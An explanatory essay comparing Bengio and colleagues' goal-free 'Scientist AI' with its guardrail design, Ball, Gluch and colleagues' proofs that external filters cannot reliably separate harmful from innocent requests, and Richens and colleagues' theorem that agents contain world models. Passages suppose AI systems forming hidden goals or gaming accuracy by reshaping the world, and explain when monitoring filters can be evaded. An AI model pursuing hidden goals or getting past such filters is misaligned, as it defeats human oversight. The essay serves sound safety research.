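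This design addresses harmful conduct better than harmful text. Scientist AI would have no goal that lying could serve, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers could train a network to generate answers from its probabilities if needed. With that network, it could write a swindler's letter, as a language model can.

When the paper appeared, researchers had used the underlying methods only for subject-specific theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate. One theoretical advantage of the plan is that its estimates should approach the correct probabilities as computing power increases. But this holds only in the limit, and a real system may never find some important theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. If a danger appears only in a theory the system has missed, averaging over the theories it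 has found won't reveal that danger.

### Accurate answers that do harm

A correct explanation of how to make a virus more lethal is a harmful output, even from a system that has no goals. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and list biological weapons, explosives and political propaganda among the things a user could design with Scientist AI. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with some goal would do next, doing what it answers and reporting the result.

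They propose using a second copy of the system as a guardrail. The second copy estimates the probability that releasing the first copy's answer would cause harm, and blocks the answer if the probability is too high. Because safety rules are ambiguous, the guardrail considers several interpretations of them. The table gives an invented example of a request and a rule against endangering people.

| Interpretation of the rule | Weight | Probability that the answer breaks the rule |
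| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Broad | 0.1 | 0.40 |

The weighted average is about 0.05, so a guardrail that limits the average to 0.1 would release the answer. A stricter guardrail would block it because the probability exceeds 0.1 under one plausible interpretation. Bengio and colleagues suggest both tests. The stricter one would block more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones, including some that a vaccine researcher needs.

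For hazardous know-how, the guardrail is a system-based control, so it would not protect a model with open weights. It also needs enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a dangerous answer, so removing that knowledge from both copies would weaken it. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone can't solve the problem of misuse and that laws, regulation and international treaties are also necessary.

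### Whether prediction can stay free of goals

A forecast can influence the event it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing if customers hear that it is safe, but a 95 per cent chance if they hear that it will probably fail and rush to withdraw their money. Let f be the published probability of failure and g(f) the actual probability after customers have heard it. The forecast is accurate if

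f = g(f)

In this example, forecasts of 2 and 95 per cent are both accurate. Training for accuracy therefore favours neither, but the choice between them could ruin the bank.

Bengio and colleagues would ask for the probability of failure on the assumption that nobody sees the forecast. That question has a single answer, but publishing the forecast may make it wrong, so they would also have a second copy of the system estimate the consequences of publishing it. If a question's assumptions contradict the data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer is equally valid. The guardrail should reject such questions.

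A system trained for long-term accuracy might also learn that it can improve its score by making the world more predictable. Scientist AI would avoid this incentive by learning from a fixed dataset, without feedback from the effects of its answers. It would start fresh with each question, so it would have no memory in which to keep a plan.

The researchers also think that a preference for simpler theories would discourage ones with hidden goals. Describing a goal takes extra bits, which reduce the theory's weight, and pursuing it would use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions. This argument is plausible but far from conclusive, because a theory that is 10 bits longer makes up for its length if it reduces the log loss by one bit on each of 10 observations. A theory also has to describe how people pursue goals to predict them well, so adding a goal of its own might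 take few extra bits. Bengio and colleagues say this risk needs more research.

### Limits on filters outside the model

A guardrail works only if it can distinguish dangerous requests or answers from harmless ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no filter outside the model can always do this. They consider an untrusted language model and a filter without access to its weights. The designers may query the model while training the filter, but afterwards the filter has to work without further queries.

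They prove four main results about filters that accept or reject text. Each depends on an assumption from cryptography, the study of secure communication.

| What the filter checks | Which filters the result covers | Further condition | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | Those that run much faster than the model | None | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Requests | All efficient filters | The model and the attacker share a secret | One-way functions exist |
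| Requests | All efficient filters | The model has a public encryption key | Public-key encryption exists |
| Answers | All efficient filters, even some with more computing power than the model | Neither the filter nor the model can directly look up how harmful an answer is | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message that only the holder of a private key can read. "Efficient" means that running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Cryptographers generally believe these assumptions, and much of internet security relies on similar ones, but nobody has proved them.

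For requests, the results state that there are models for which a filter F can hardly do better than chance:

|P(F rejects a harmful request) − P(F rejects an innocent request)| ≤ ε

where ε is extremely small. A filter that lets through 99 per cent of innocent requests must then let through about 99 per cent of the harmful ones as well. Ball and colleagues extend the argument to some filters that rewrite suspicious requests instead of rejecting them.

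These theorems prove that such models exist, but not that the models companies sell are among them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but reply that attackers have often exploited weaknesses that once seemed theoretical, such as the flaw used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million through the Ethereum digital currency system. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will always work. It doesn't estimate how often a filter would fail on an ordinary model, and a filter that stops most attacks may still be worth having.

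The results on filtering requests also assume that innocent requests vary widely and that the filter should usually accept them. They therefore don't cover a service that accepts only a short list of fixed questions, though such a service would be far less useful than a chatbot. The theorems also don't cover methods that inspect or change the model's weights.

The theorems also don't apply to a model that is unable to produce the harmful output, because the proofs use models that can produce it. If anything, the theorems strengthen the case for removing hazardous knowledge from the model where possible, since a filter can't provide the same guarantee.

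### From the theorem to a claim about judgement

Ball and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement, and they apply it directly to Scientist AI. If the guardrail is weaker than the system it protects against, the theorem about requests means that the guardrail can't be relied on in every case. If the guardrail is equally capable, they ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all.

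This is a reasonable challenge when both systems do the same work with the same resources. But the untrusted system might be an agent that can operate equipment or run a long project, while the guardrail only estimates the risk of each step. A second opinion can also be useful when both systems are equally capable. A bank may require two equally qualified employees to approve a large payment because one of them might be dishonest.

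They raise a similar objection to using one copy of Scientist AI to check another, asking why the second copy is necessary if the design makes the first trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues have an answer, because their guardrail also protects against dishonest users. A perfectly honest system could still give a correct weapon design to someone who asked for it.

The theorem about answers is harder to get around, since it covers filters more powerful than the model. But it relies on a kind of harm that no efficient filter can recognise from the text. Combining intelligence and judgement in one system would help if the model already had information that its answer was harmful, as a deceptive model might. An honest model without that information would have to do the same difficult calculation as the filter.

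Ball and colleagues also argue that AI sometimes needs agency, because carrying out an action may be the only way to find out how harmful it is. Even where that is true, it does not mean the AI system has to act. Under the plan for Scientist AI, people can perform or simulate the experiments and give the system the results. Carrying out a potentially catastrophic action would also be the worst way to test it.

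The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they separate different things. Scientist AI combines general intelligence with the ability to estimate harm, and leaves out goals. The theorems concern judgement placed in a filter outside the model. They show that a small external filter can't guarantee safety for every model, but they don't show that a system without goals can't judge harm. In their closing discussion, Ball and colleagues write more cautiously that merging intelligence and judgement "might be necessary" for alignment.

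### Agents contain world models, but the converse fails

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently capable agent chooses between different goals can work out how the agent's environment behaves. The proof doesn't show that every world model comes with a competent agent, so it doesn't rule out a goal-free predictor.

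For example, a robot might have to choose between repairing a machine itself and finding an engineer who can. If it reliably chooses the option more likely to succeed, its choice shows which option that is. An algorithm can present many such choices and combine the results into a model of the environment.

The theorem assumes a fully observed environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and rules that don't change. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent. If the agent can handle sequences of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, then

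|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose n is 101 and δ is 0.5, so the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one. For an outcome with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. For an outcome with probability 0.001, the bound is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the outcome as impossible without violating the bound. To guarantee an error below 0.0005 for this outcome, the formula would require sequences of about 16,000 sub-goals.

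A generally competent agent may therefore lack knowledge of rare events. These could include an unusual hazardous procedure, but also, for a driving agent, an unusual kind of crash. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model.

They tested the method on agents in small artificial environments with 20 states and five actions. The recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals. This happened even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

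The theorem implies that an agent able to reliably achieve long sequences of goals involving people must contain a good deal of information about how people respond. A system without a human model could therefore be a general agent only in environments where people have little effect on the outcome.

The converse, that every world model contains an agent, is false. A map of a city doesn't contain a destination, and a driving model doesn't determine whether a planner avoids collisions or seeks them. Richens and colleagues describe the relationship between an environment, a goal and a policy (the rule for choosing actions). A planner can work out a policy from a model of the environment and a goal, but it needs both.

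Even with both, planning may be too difficult. Someone can know all the rules of Go and still play badly. In Scientist AI, the inference machine would do much of the planning, because it has to answer questions about which actions would lead to which results. A user would then need to add only a goal and a program that acts on the answers.

Language models are closer to being agents than a map is, because they also learn to imitate what people do. Bengio and colleagues don't consider a language model goal-directed after pretraining alone, but they note that a prompt can give it a goal, and it will then write what a person with that goal might write. Leaving goals out of training can therefore prevent a system from pursuing harmful aims of its own, but a user with unrestricted access can still supply them.
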